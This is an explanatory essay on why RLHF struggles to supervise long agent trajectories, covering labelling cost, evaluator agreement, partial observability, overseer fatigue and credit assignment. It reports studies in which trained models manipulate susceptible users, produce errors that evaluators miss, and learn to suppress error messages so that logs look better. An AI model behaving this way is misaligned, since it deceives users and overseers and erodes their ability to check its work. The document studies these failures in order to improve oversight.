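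The time limits also matter, because reading 5,000 tokens normally takes about 15 minutes, so evaluators with three minutes had to depend heavily on the model's argument. With enough time to check the passage, they would probably have caught more invented quotations. The researchers didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But time pressure can't fully explain the effect, because the judgements behind the first question-answering reward had no time limit.

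The models were also small, and a stronger model might have earned the reward by getting more answers right. A replication with current models and several time limits would be useful. The study is good evidence that ordinary RLHF can make errors harder to find, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens in today's products.

Wen and colleagues also failed to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. This kind of probe is almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this study.

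*Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes models indifferent to the truth, so they produce empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that are true but misleading, as well as sycophancy and false claims.

### Manipulating susceptible users

Unlike paid raters, users who click a thumbs-up have no instructions and have a personal stake in the answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings.

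Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models also learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The policy responds to each conversation separately, so it can learn a harmful habit for one type of user without losing reward on the others. The habit is also hard to find, because at that rate a random sample of 50 conversations would include no susceptible users about 36% of the time.

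The researchers tried mixing in safety training and using AI judges to remove harmful outputs from the training data. Both measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how many were susceptible, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such people are or how well the tactics would work on them. It is still a strong reason not to train directly on raw user ratings, and the GPT-4o update suggests that developers are tempted to do so.

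### Faults that better RLHF can fix, and faults it can't

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed RLHF's weaknesses in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem *tractable* if developers could reasonably solve it by using better methods within RLHF, and *fundamental* if developers would have to avoid RLHF or compensate with other safeguards.

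The problems classed as tractable include careless mistakes by raters, unrepresentative groups of raters, and reward models that generalise badly from correct labels. The later experiments mostly support this classification. New comparisons and ensembles greatly reduce the damage caused by a reward model's errors, though they don't make the model perfect.

The survey lists reward hacking as a fundamental problem because any learned reward is imperfect and strong optimisation will find some of its errors. It also calls it a fundamental problem that people can't judge difficult work and can be misled. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would only make the reward model better at predicting their mistaken judgements. A single reward function also can't represent people who want incompatible things, no matter how good the data is.

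The division between tractable and fundamental problems is less clean in practice. Casper and colleagues treat mistakes caused by lack of time as tractable, but they also describe a fundamental trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback. Giving Wen's evaluators fifteen minutes instead of three would let them read the whole passage, but each label would take five times as long. That might be practical for a question about a short text, but it is much less so when the output is a week's worth of work.

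## How people judge what an agent did over many steps

Suppose a hospital group asks an agent how long patients wait for a first appointment. At step 6 of 120, the agent loads 12,000 referrals. At step 40 it runs a command that deletes every row with a missing value, which removes 2,000 referrals that have no appointment date because those patients are still waiting. The agent then calculates an average wait of 31 days, draws a chart for each clinic and writes a report. If the deleted patients have waited 90 days on average so far, the true figure is at least 41 days.

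Someone who reads only the report sees a clear answer and tidy charts, based on a plausible 10,000 patients. In its summary, the agent mentions that it "cleaned the data", which is true. The full log contains the command and the new row count, but no error message. To catch the mistake, an evaluator has to remember the 12,000 from step 6, notice that the number has changed, and work out why a date might be missing. Even the complete log is of little use to someone who doesn't know how hospitals record referrals.

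Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, collected 619 failed trajectories from six models doing office tasks across several desktop applications. One agent, asked to audit subscriptions, skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up charges instead. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. More than four-fifths of the failures began with a misreading of the screen, a bad plan or a wrong decision about when to stop, rather than a slip such as a misplaced click. These mistakes typically went 17 steps without a visible symptom, and 60% became visible only at the final step.

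### What careful labelling costs

The most detailed public figures on the cost of checking trajectories come from NVIDIA. For a benchmark released in September 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, had people label every step of 305 recorded attempts at computer tasks. One task was to build a quarterly business review from a spreadsheet, a written report and a slide presentation. The tasks had about nine subgoals each, to be completed in order, and the attempts averaged 55 steps. For each step, annotators saw a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action, and recorded four things:

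- which subgoal the step was aimed at
- whether that subgoal was feasible in the environment
- whether the step made observable progress
- whether the step completed the subgoal for the first time

This produced 67,264 labels. The guidelines defined progress strictly. If the subgoal was to add a slide, clicking the button that created it counted as progress, but checking again that the slide existed did not.

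The team of 25 annotators and reviewers came from five countries. Annotators had a degree and at least six months' experience of labelling computer-use agents, and passed tests in English, Linux and the labelling procedure. They were not allowed to use language models. An experienced reviewer labelled each trajectory before seeing the annotator's labels, and sent the annotator's work back if the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps.

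Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. The project took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 16 hours per trajectory and 18 minutes per step. In 2017, raters needed a few seconds per comparison.

Suppose a developer wanted 10,000 comparisons of two trajectories, with each trajectory examined this closely. At 16 hours a trajectory, that would take

10,000 × 2 × 16 = 320,000 hours

A team of 25 working full-time would need more than six years to make 10,000 comparisons, and by then the policy that produced the trajectories would be long out of date. At $16 an hour, wages alone would come to about $5.1 million. Even 10,000 comparisons is not a large dataset for chatbot training, where a single open collection has more than 40,000.

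Using each trajectory in several comparisons would reduce the time needed. If raters ranked nine attempts at each task together, as some raters did for InstructGPT, 10,000 pairs would need only 2,500 trajectories and 40,000 hours, but the problem of overlapping pairs would remain.

A bare verdict also takes much less work than step labels. Comparing two 55-step trajectories takes one judgement, while labelling them fully takes 440. If raters spent one hour on each trajectory instead of 16 hours, the 10,000 comparisons would take 20,000 hours. But much of the saving would come from reading less, and a hurried reader is likely to skip the command at step 40. *OSWorld-Pro* doesn't measure how much accuracy a quicker verdict would lose. In Wen's experiment, readers with three minutes per answer accepted most of the wrong ones after the model was trained, which suggests that the loss could be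 large.

### Where people agree about trajectories

Wang and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the annotator's labels with the reviewer's blind ones. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters a lot when one answer is rare. In this case, 10.6% of steps completed a subgoal, so two people who each assigned that label at random at this rate would still agree on 81% of steps (0.106² + 0.894²). Agreeing on 90% of steps would give a kappa of only 0.47. Wang's team found a kappa of 0.940 for this label, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 99% of steps.

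The team also tested AI judges on the same labels. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, received the whole trajectory, including screenshots, in one request. The table compares its macro-F1 scores with the human reviewer's. Macro-F1 measures accuracy on "yes" and "no" answers separately and averages the two, so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one.

| Label for each step | Kappa between two people | Human score | AI judge's score |
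|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Made progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed the subgoal | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The AI judge nearly matched people at recognising what a step was for and whether it finished the job, but it was much worse at judging whether the step's aim was feasible. It scored 61.9 on feasibility, only about 16 points more than a judge that called everything feasible would score. People marked 15.3% of steps as aimed at something infeasible, while the AI judge marked only 5.1%. The same model marked 9.7% with reasoning turned off, so reasoning made it less likely to mark steps as infeasible.

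People also found feasibility and progress harder to judge than the other two labels. A menu option may look missing until someone opens the right submenu. If an agent adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug in the same edit, one careful evaluator could call that progress and another could disagree.

These differences matter less for a whole trajectory. The AI judge agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was eventually completed, compared with 95.6% for the human reviewer. The AI judge cost about 82 cents per trajectory, while 16 hours of human work at $16 an hour costs about $260. It is a reasonable substitute for people for counting finished subgoals, but a poor one for deciding whether a particular step was worth taking.

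The step labels also show detours that don't appear in a count of finished subgoals. In one run, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. Its runs sometimes included long detours like this even when it completed every subgoal.

The annotators agreed so often partly because Wang's team prepared the work carefully. The team dropped every task whose goal scored below 5 out of 5 for clarity, and gave annotators a corrected list of subgoals in order. A step could be aimed only at the current subgoal or the next one, and anything marked infeasible automatically counted as neither progress nor completion. The hospital's question would be harder to label, because nobody told the agent what to do about missing dates.

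Clear criteria also produced high agreement in a study of safety. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents plan safely when they use tools over many steps. In one case, a user asks an agent to book theatre seats for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time". The written criterion requires the agent to notice, before it tries to book, that it has no list of names. Two people read the complete records of 216 trajectories and judged every step, because an agent can take a serious risk and still end with a harmless result. They labelled each trajectory safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons, and agreed on 210 of them (97.2%).

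People agree less about what went wrong than about whether anything did. In *LocalLSTC*, Li, Paik and Sui (2026) had two PhD-level AI researchers check 185 desktop trajectories for five kinds of unresolved failure, such as repeating an action that plainly wasn't working or stopping without evidence that the task was done. The two researchers agreed on whether a trajectory contained any of the five failures in 87.6% of cases (kappa = 0.751), but they gave identical sets of labels to only 63.2% of trajectories.

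The two researchers agreed more on some types of failure than others. Pointless repetition had the highest kappa, 0.792, probably because it is visible in the log. Judging whether an agent responded sensibly to a problem requires more interpretation. One researcher found ineffective recovery in 28.1% of trajectories and the other in 18.4%, with a kappa of 0.641. Both could also see the score from the benchmark's automatic checker, and they were instructed to treat a zero as a failure unless the log clearly showed otherwise. A rater judging a task with no such checker would have less evidence.

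People can agree on what caused an agent to fail. Hu and colleagues asked ten graduate researchers to find the decisive mistake in each of the study's 619 failed trajectories, defined as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have succeeded. The researchers could inspect the screenshots, the tool outputs and the saved state of the computer. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. A precise definition and access to the files seem to help people agree, although these researchers already knew that every trajectory had failed.

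These agreement rates are higher than the 60% to 77% typical of comparisons between short texts, but the questions were different. Whether an agent saved a file is a factual question, while choosing the better of two summaries depends partly on taste. None of the four studies asked people to choose the better of two long trajectories, which is the judgement RLHF would need. Raters would have to weigh a faster attempt against a more careful one, or a small error against a long detour, and they would probably agree less often.

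### Agreement is not accuracy

Two evaluators who read only the hospital report would both approve it. They would agree perfectly, and they would both be wrong.

The formula used earlier to estimate raters' accuracy from their agreement has the same problem. An agreement rate of 82% is equally consistent with raters who are right 90% of the time and raters who are right 10% of the time. The higher figure was a safe assumption for summaries, because raters had the source text and their errors were mostly slips, but the lower figure may be more realistic for a well-hidden mistake in a long trajectory.

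Collecting extra labels then makes the problem worse. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of spotting the deleted patients, a majority of three will spot them less than 3% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority verdict would confidently rate the report as good.

The same caution applies to the AI judge in *OSWorld-Pro*. Its score measures how closely its judgments match people's, so the score can't reveal mistakes that both missed. Finding those mistakes takes an independent source of truth, such as the original data or an error planted on purpose.

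### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a policy when evaluators see only part of what happened. In their model, the evaluator sees a visible record o, such as a log or a report. The evaluator then considers which full sequences of events s could lie behind it, and values the record at the average over those possibilities:

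apparent value of o = Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

G(s) is the true value of the events, and B(s|o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to them after seeing the record. When comparing two records, the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but uses the events' apparent values, as judged from the record, instead of their true values. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so the reward model learns the apparent value and the policy learns to maximise it.

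In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install a software package. It can run the installer normally, run it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. The evaluator sees only the log. A failed installation with suppressed errors leaves the same empty log as no installation.

Suppose the installer works half the time, and an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the step. If we assign invented values of −8 to a hidden failure and 0 to a skipped step, the apparent value of an empty log is 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2.

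| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| Installation failed, errors shown | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, errors suppressed | Nothing | −8 | −2 |
| Agent skipped it | Nothing | 0 | −2 |

Running the installer normally is worth 3 on average and looks worth 3. Suppressing the errors is worth 1 but looks worth 4, so RLHF teaches the agent to suppress errors. Lang's team call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy looks better to evaluators than a reference policy does, and that they overestimate it by more. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever produces the better-looking log.

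A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If the evaluator thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely, an empty log would look worse than an error message, and the agent would do best to show its errors.

But suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose a second package installs silently when it succeeds, but the agent can choose to print a long log instead. A silent installation is worth 10 and a logged one 8, because the user would rather not read the log. If the evaluator thinks an empty log means success only 60% of the time, and that otherwise the agent did nothing, the silent installation appears to be worth 6, so the agent learns to print the log. The paper's term for this is *overjustification*, where the policy gives up real value so that evaluators underestimate it less. An agent that spends its time writing elaborate progress notes instead of looking into missing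 dates would be doing the same thing.

Too much trust is no better, because if the installation can fail and the evaluator reads every empty log as success, the agent's safest choice is to skip the installation.

The reason RLHF must produce one of these two faults is short enough to give here. Let O be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's results, and U the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. Then

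apparent quality = true quality + O − U

The policy that RLHF prefers has higher apparent quality but lower true quality than the policy that is truly best, so its O − U must be larger. This requires a higher O, a lower U, or both.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same visible record, that evaluators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for the reward it learns. It also requires the policy RLHF selects to differ from the truly best one. DPO does not avoid the problem, because it learns from the same choices. The result would not hold for an evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, since that evaluator's estimates would be right on average whatever the log contained, but no real evaluator meets those conditions.

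Lang and colleagues tested the two installation problems with a simulated evaluator, varying how suspicious the evaluator was. In the first problem, the trained agent switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, the results matched the theory in all but four settings. The environments were tiny, with a handful of possible actions, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real agents behave this way.

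The theory is optimistic in assuming that the agent can shape what the evaluator sees only through its effects on the world. Real agents usually write their own summaries, which gives training a much more direct way to make their work look better.

### When the true reward can still be recovered

If a developer knows what evaluators believe about what happened when they see each record, the developer can sometimes infer from their choices how much they value each outcome. In the silent-installation example, comparisons show that an empty log is worth 6 to the evaluator. Suppose other evidence shows that skipping the installation is worth 0. The developer knows that the evaluator sees a 60% chance that an empty log means success, so 6 = 0.6 × (value of a silent success) + 0.4 × 0, and a silent success must be worth 10. The reward model can then score silent success correctly, and the agent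 no longer needs to print the long log.

This fails when two different events leave the same record and nothing else distinguishes them. For example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Evaluators' choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely they think each one is. A reward function that gives a very high score to suppressing errors, and a correspondingly low one to showing them, would predict the same choices, so no amount of data would rule it out.

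Lang and colleagues state the general rule that evaluators would make the same choices if the true values changed in a way that averages out to zero under every belief the evaluators could form. Developers therefore can't detect such a change from feedback. If no such change is possible within the kind of reward function the developer is using, the choices determine the true values up to a harmless constant. In that case, small mistakes about what evaluators believe cause only small mistakes in the recovered values.

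In four small experiments, ordinary RLHF picked the wrong policy every time. A version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account picked the right policy in three of the four. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that experiment didn't determine which policy was right either.

Finding out what people believe is difficult. A person reading a report on waiting times doesn't assign a probability to every possible sequence of 120 steps. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests that people instead think in terms of a few features, such as "the data are complete" or "the method is sound". An evaluator's verdict then depends on how strongly each feature seems present and how much the evaluator cares about it.

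Their example comes from an early RLHF experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching a video thought it had succeeded, when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. Ordinary RLHF would reward the robot for holding its hand there. But if the developer knows that the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp, their approval becomes evidence in favour of grasping. Similarly, approval of the hospital report could count in favour of using complete data, because the evaluator thought the agent had used it.

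Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be recovered if the beliefs people form across all the records they see span, in the linear-algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur. The developer doesn't need to know the exact features people have in mind, as long as the developer's model can express the same values and judgements. Lang and Forré propose adapting a large AI model to supply those features. Their work is entirely theoretical, and applying it would require handling evaluators who believe different things about the same report.

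A simpler remedy is to let some evaluators see everything. Lang and colleagues mention combining a small number of expensive, fully informed judgements with many cheap ones. But an evaluator who has the full log and one hour to read it is still judging from partial information, because they won't have time to read most of it.

### Attention, fatigue and skill

The annotators in *OSWorld-Pro* had hours for each task, written rules and a colleague checking their work. Many people who oversee agents have none of these. They are users with their own work to finish, and the agent interrupts them to ask for permission.

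Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that under these conditions "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent repeatedly asks for approval, the user gradually stops reading the requests. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (*automation bias*), and find it harder to form their own view once they have seen the machine's.

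Over time, people who hand over a task get less practice at it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the result as an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it needs help. An analyst who no longer cleans data by hand may eventually stop wondering why a date is missing.

Mitchell and colleagues add that this could feed back into training. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, hasty approvals reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less likely to look closely. In the installation example, an agent trained by an evaluator who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 60% learns to show its errors, but the same training teaches it to hide them if months of uneventful approvals lower that estimate to 25%.

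*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws mostly on research into earlier kinds of automation, where automation bias and loss of vigilance are well documented. The evidence about AI agents is newer and more limited. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A more relevant study found that experienced programmers overseeing coding agents often assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell's group think the training loop could happen, but they offer no measurements of it.

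People may learn to judge what agents do, as they learned to judge search results. This will probably be harder, because a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow as it unfolds. But this difference doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, particularly if they have training and better tools.

The agreement figures, however, suggest that fatigue didn't make people careless, at least among paid evaluators. Trained people who worked for 5 to 20 hours on a single trajectory still agreed closely with a second person who hadn't seen their labels. If they had become careless, their labels should have diverged. But tired annotators may all overlook the same thing, and *OSWorld-Pro* doesn't report whether agreement fell towards the end of a long trajectory or after months on the job.

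The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different people. Professionals who review a recording afterwards, with no stake in the result, can judge a well-specified task reliably, but users approving actions during a busy day probably can't. This adds to the case against training directly on users' approvals, even though developers have millions of them and they cost far less than expert labels.

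Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend resemble what Wang's team already did. One is to have people record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, as the reviewers did in their blind pass. Another is to separate the evaluator's job from that of the person who benefits when the work is approved. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. Organisations could watch for signs such as falling review times on increasingly complex work, but this is workplace surveillance, and employees who know about it can leave the review window open longer. Users may also resist some of these measures, since early evidence suggests that they dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

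The most informative suggestion is to plant known errors in some trajectories and count how many evaluators catch. This measures accuracy directly, which agreement between evaluators can't do, but even a rough estimate takes many hours. If evaluators caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for their true detection rate would run from about 36% to 81%, and at 16 hours per trajectory the work would take 320 hours. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones agents really make, because an evaluator who spots every planted typo might still not notice 2,000 missing patients.

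## Giving credit to individual steps

Even when an evaluator judges a long trajectory correctly, training gets only one judgment of the whole attempt. *Credit assignment* means working out which of the agent's steps contributed to its success or failure, so that training can make the helpful steps more likely.

### The same score for every step

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the hospital's question about waiting times, and a program checks each answer against the true figure. Two attempts keep the patients who have no appointment date and succeed, scoring 1. The other six delete them and score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group, calculates these advantages:

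success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Everything the agent wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's number. In a failed attempt, the command that deleted 2,000 patients' records gets −0.58, and so do the steps that opened the right file and labelled the charts correctly. A pointless web search in a successful attempt gets +1.73.

Some of these errors cancel out. All eight attempts loaded the referrals correctly, so that step gets 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero, and training barely changes how often the agent does it. But suppose three attempts also compared the clinic codes with an official list, which is a good habit, and all three then failed because of the deletion. The comparison gets −0.58 three times, so the agent learns to do it less.

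Over thousands of groups, attempts with the habit should succeed more often than attempts without it, and training will eventually favour it, but this takes many attempts. If the habit raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, a standard statistical test needs about 290 attempts with it and 290 without it to detect the difference reliably. Training doesn't run such a test, but it learns from the same noisy results.

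Early decisions are the hardest to credit because so much can still go wrong after them. Suppose the right first decision makes success possible, the wrong one makes it impossible, and each later step has a 2% chance of ruining the attempt. With 10 steps to go, the right decision leads to success 82% of the time. With 50 steps to go this falls to 36%, and with 100 to 13%. At 100 steps, even if all eight attempts in a group start correctly, all eight fail about a third of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

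A typical agent trajectory runs for 10 to more than 100 turns and often exceeds 100,000 tokens, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment. By comparison, a solution to an easy maths problem takes about 500 tokens.

### Why chatbot methods inherit the problem

The algorithms that developers use to train chatbots were built to score and adjust a single answer as a whole. This is crude, but an answer of a few hundred words contains few separate decisions, and the model can write thousands of alternatives with little compute.

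Developers can apply the same algorithms to an agent by treating its trajectory as one very long answer. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWEET-RL* that these methods then make no explicit attempt to divide credit between turns, so their updates are noisy and they need many samples. DPO, for example, uses one comparison of two 55-step trajectories to raise the relative probability of every step in the preferred one and lower that of every step in the other. The comparison provides at most one bit of information for updating 110 steps. If the rater missed a hidden mistake, the update may move most of their probabilities in the wrong direction.

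PPO is a partial exception, because its value model can in principle give each step its own credit. But this works only if the model's predictions are accurate, and for agents they often aren't.

### When one attempt takes half a day

Collecting more samples reduces noise, but long attempts are slow. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce the results of machine learning papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. At 12 hours each, the 580 attempts needed to detect the good habit would take about 7,000 hours in total. Liu's team could run more than 10,000 isolated computing environments at once, which lets attempts run in parallel but doesn't shorten any of them.

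To solve this, the team limited each attempt to two hours in the first stage of reinforcement learning, then four, then six, and an AI judge scored whatever code existed at the deadline. With a shorter limit, less time passes between early decisions and the score, and each day produces more scores. Even a shortened attempt was too long for the model to read at once, so the team also split each one into overlapping pieces that all started with the task and the paper.

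Fine-tuning the model on pieces of long trajectories by Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the agent's score on PaperBench, a benchmark of reproducing research papers, from 38.63 to 55.92. Reinforcement learning with successively longer limits added less, bringing the score to 57.29, 58.65 and then 62.59. Each stage also added more training, so it is unclear how much of this later gain came from the longer limits.

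Reinforcement learning helped less on other tasks. It raised the number of problems solved from 304 to 314 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and from 7 to 8 on a set of 48 difficult command-line tasks. Deadlines may also discourage careful groundwork, since work that only helps in the ninth hour gets no reward if the task ends after two.

### Dividing a final score among the steps

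Another approach is to get more information out of each attempt. A *value function*, such as PPO's value model, can estimate the chance of success from any point in a trajectory, and the credit for a step is the change in that estimate. If the estimate is 60% before the hospital agent deletes the patients and 5% afterwards, the deletion gets a credit of −0.55. Opening the right file earlier could get positive credit even though the attempt failed.

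The estimates are hard to learn because an agent's value function has to predict success from unfinished work, often in a kind of task it has rarely seen. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. PPO with a learned value function succeeded 54.4% of the time, while GRPO succeeded 77.9% of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller, at 80.4% against 83.3%.

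**Giving the critic the answer.** Zhou and colleagues made the estimates easier by giving the *critic*, the model that judges each turn, information the agent doesn't have. In one of their tasks, an agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines for a simulated user. The initial request omits important details, and the agent has up to ten rounds to ask about them. Ten hidden tests then check whether the function works. During training the critic has access to the reference code, so it can rate a question about an unusual input as useful.

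The critic learns from pairs of trajectories, one of which did better on the tests. It adds up the scores of a trajectory's turns, as Christiano's team did with the rewards within a video clip. Each turn's score is a log ratio between the probabilities that the critic and a frozen copy of its starting model give to the agent's words, as in DPO, but here it is averaged over the tokens in the turn. To train the agent, the researchers sampled 16 replies at each turn, ranked them with the critic, and used DPO to favour a reply from the top half over one from the bottom half.

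An 8-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of the programming tasks before training. DPO on whole trajectories raised this to 34.4%, and SWEET-RL raised it to 40.4%. When the critic couldn't see the reference code, the result fell to 31.2%, worse than using no turn scores. With only 3,000 training trajectories, SWEET-RL also did worse than whole-trajectory DPO, because the critic needed more data. Without the averaging over tokens, the agent's replies kept getting shorter, and it solved only 3.6% of tasks.

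**Measuring progress towards a known answer.** *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a critic. Its agents search a collection of documents to answer questions with short, known answers. After each search or page view, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates the probability of the correct answer given the trajectory so far. This probability should rise if the agent has found useful evidence.

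Let d be the remaining gap, measured as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The basic credit for a step is

credit = ln(d before the step / d after the step)

Suppose a search cuts the gap from 4 to 2, a repeated search leaves it at 2, a useful page cuts it to 0.5, and a misleading page raises it to 1. The four steps get 0.69, 0, 1.39 and −0.69. These add up to 1.39, which is ln(4/1), so the total depends only on the first and last gaps. The agent can't get extra credit by adding useless searches, or by widening the gap and then narrowing it again.

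A search may only find a link to the page that contains the answer, so Tao's team also gives each step a share of the credit from the next two. This sharing matters a lot in practice, although it means the exact sum no longer holds. The method also keeps GRPO's score for the final answer.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. Giving TRACE's step credits too much weight lowered the score to 31.1%, and looking too many steps ahead lowered it to 28.9%, below GRPO alone. Each setup was trained only once, so differences of about a point mean little.

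The environment's own messages can help show which steps were useful. In ALFWorld, an action that fails produces the reply "Nothing happens", while a useful one might produce "You pick up the mug". Huo and colleagues turn such messages into a score of −1 or +1, with an extra penalty when several steps in a row achieve nothing. They multiply the reward credited to each step by a weight based on this score. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 95.3%, compared with 92.0% for one of the strongest earlier methods that also trains on individual steps.

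Multiplying cannot give credit to useful steps in a failed attempt that earns zero reward, because zero times any weight is still zero. The approach therefore mainly helps by removing credit from wasted steps in successful attempts.

All of these methods depend on something that can be checked. SWEET-RL needs a reference solution, TRACE needs a short correct answer, and Huo's method needs messages that reliably indicate progress. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether TRACE would work for a software change across several files or an open-ended request with no single right response. In the hospital example, the database might reply to the fatal command with "2,000 rows deleted", which a simple rule would count as progress.

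### Judging the steps themselves

*Process feedback* scores each step on its merits instead of working backwards from the result. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people read a language model's solutions to math problems and mark each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

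The researchers used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so one doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution with steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 scores 0.38. For comparison, the researchers also trained an outcome reward model using only whether the final answers were right.

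Each reward model then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems from MATH. This competition-level benchmark was hard in 2023, but current models have largely solved it.

| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common final answer | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% |

Part of the advantage probably came from step labels marking faulty reasoning in solutions that reach the right answer. Outcome labels mark those solutions as good. Lightman's team also made each label about 2.6 times as useful by asking people to check convincing solutions with wrong answers, which had to contain a mistake the reward model had missed.

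The experiment has two limits. The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran smaller controlled tests, which also favoured process feedback. The researchers also used the reward models only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when a policy optimises against step scores.

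An earlier paper, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), was less favourable to process feedback. It found that process and outcome feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers on school-level problems. Process feedback mainly helped models reach right answers by sound reasoning. That matters more for a hospital report, where readers can check only the method, than for homework, where they can check the answer.

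Later work tried to do without the human labels. Math-Shepherd, a method from late 2023, continues a solution many times from each step and uses the share of continuations that reach the right answer as the step's score. But DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave up on them for large-scale training. Its team found that steps were hard to define, automatic labels were unreliable, and a learned step score invited reward hacking.

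Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, applied the idea of repeated continuations to agents. They let a model explore many branches of a task and scored each point in a trajectory by the average final reward of the attempts that passed through it. If four of five continuations succeed after one step and only one of five after the next, the second step was probably a mistake. They trained a reward model on these scores from three kinds of task, then used it to choose the best of five attempts on nine kinds of task.

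The average score rose from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5 when the trained reward model chose among several. An untrained AI judge with the same 8 billion parameters scored 52.1, no better than a single attempt. On a set of planning puzzles, however, using the trained reward model lowered the score from 37.7 to 33.3. Like Lightman's, this experiment tested selection rather than training.

### Why an agent's steps are harder to label than a proof's

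A reader can check a step in a proof from the page alone, by seeing whether it follows from the earlier steps. An agent's step is harder to judge because it acts on files, websites and people, and its quality depends on their state. Deleting rows with missing values, for example, is routine in some datasets but removes important data from others. An agent's sensible choice can also turn out badly because a website was down, whereas a correct proof step stays correct.

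Whether a step is useful is a separate question, and the *OSWorld-Pro* annotators found it one of the harder ones to answer. A proof can also contain useless steps, but they rarely do any harm.

Running an agent repeatedly from the same step can replace human judgement of that step only when the environment can be restored exactly to its state at that point. This is easy in a text game but often impossible after an agent has sent an email. Giving the model the same text again isn't enough, because the text may leave out something that affects the result.

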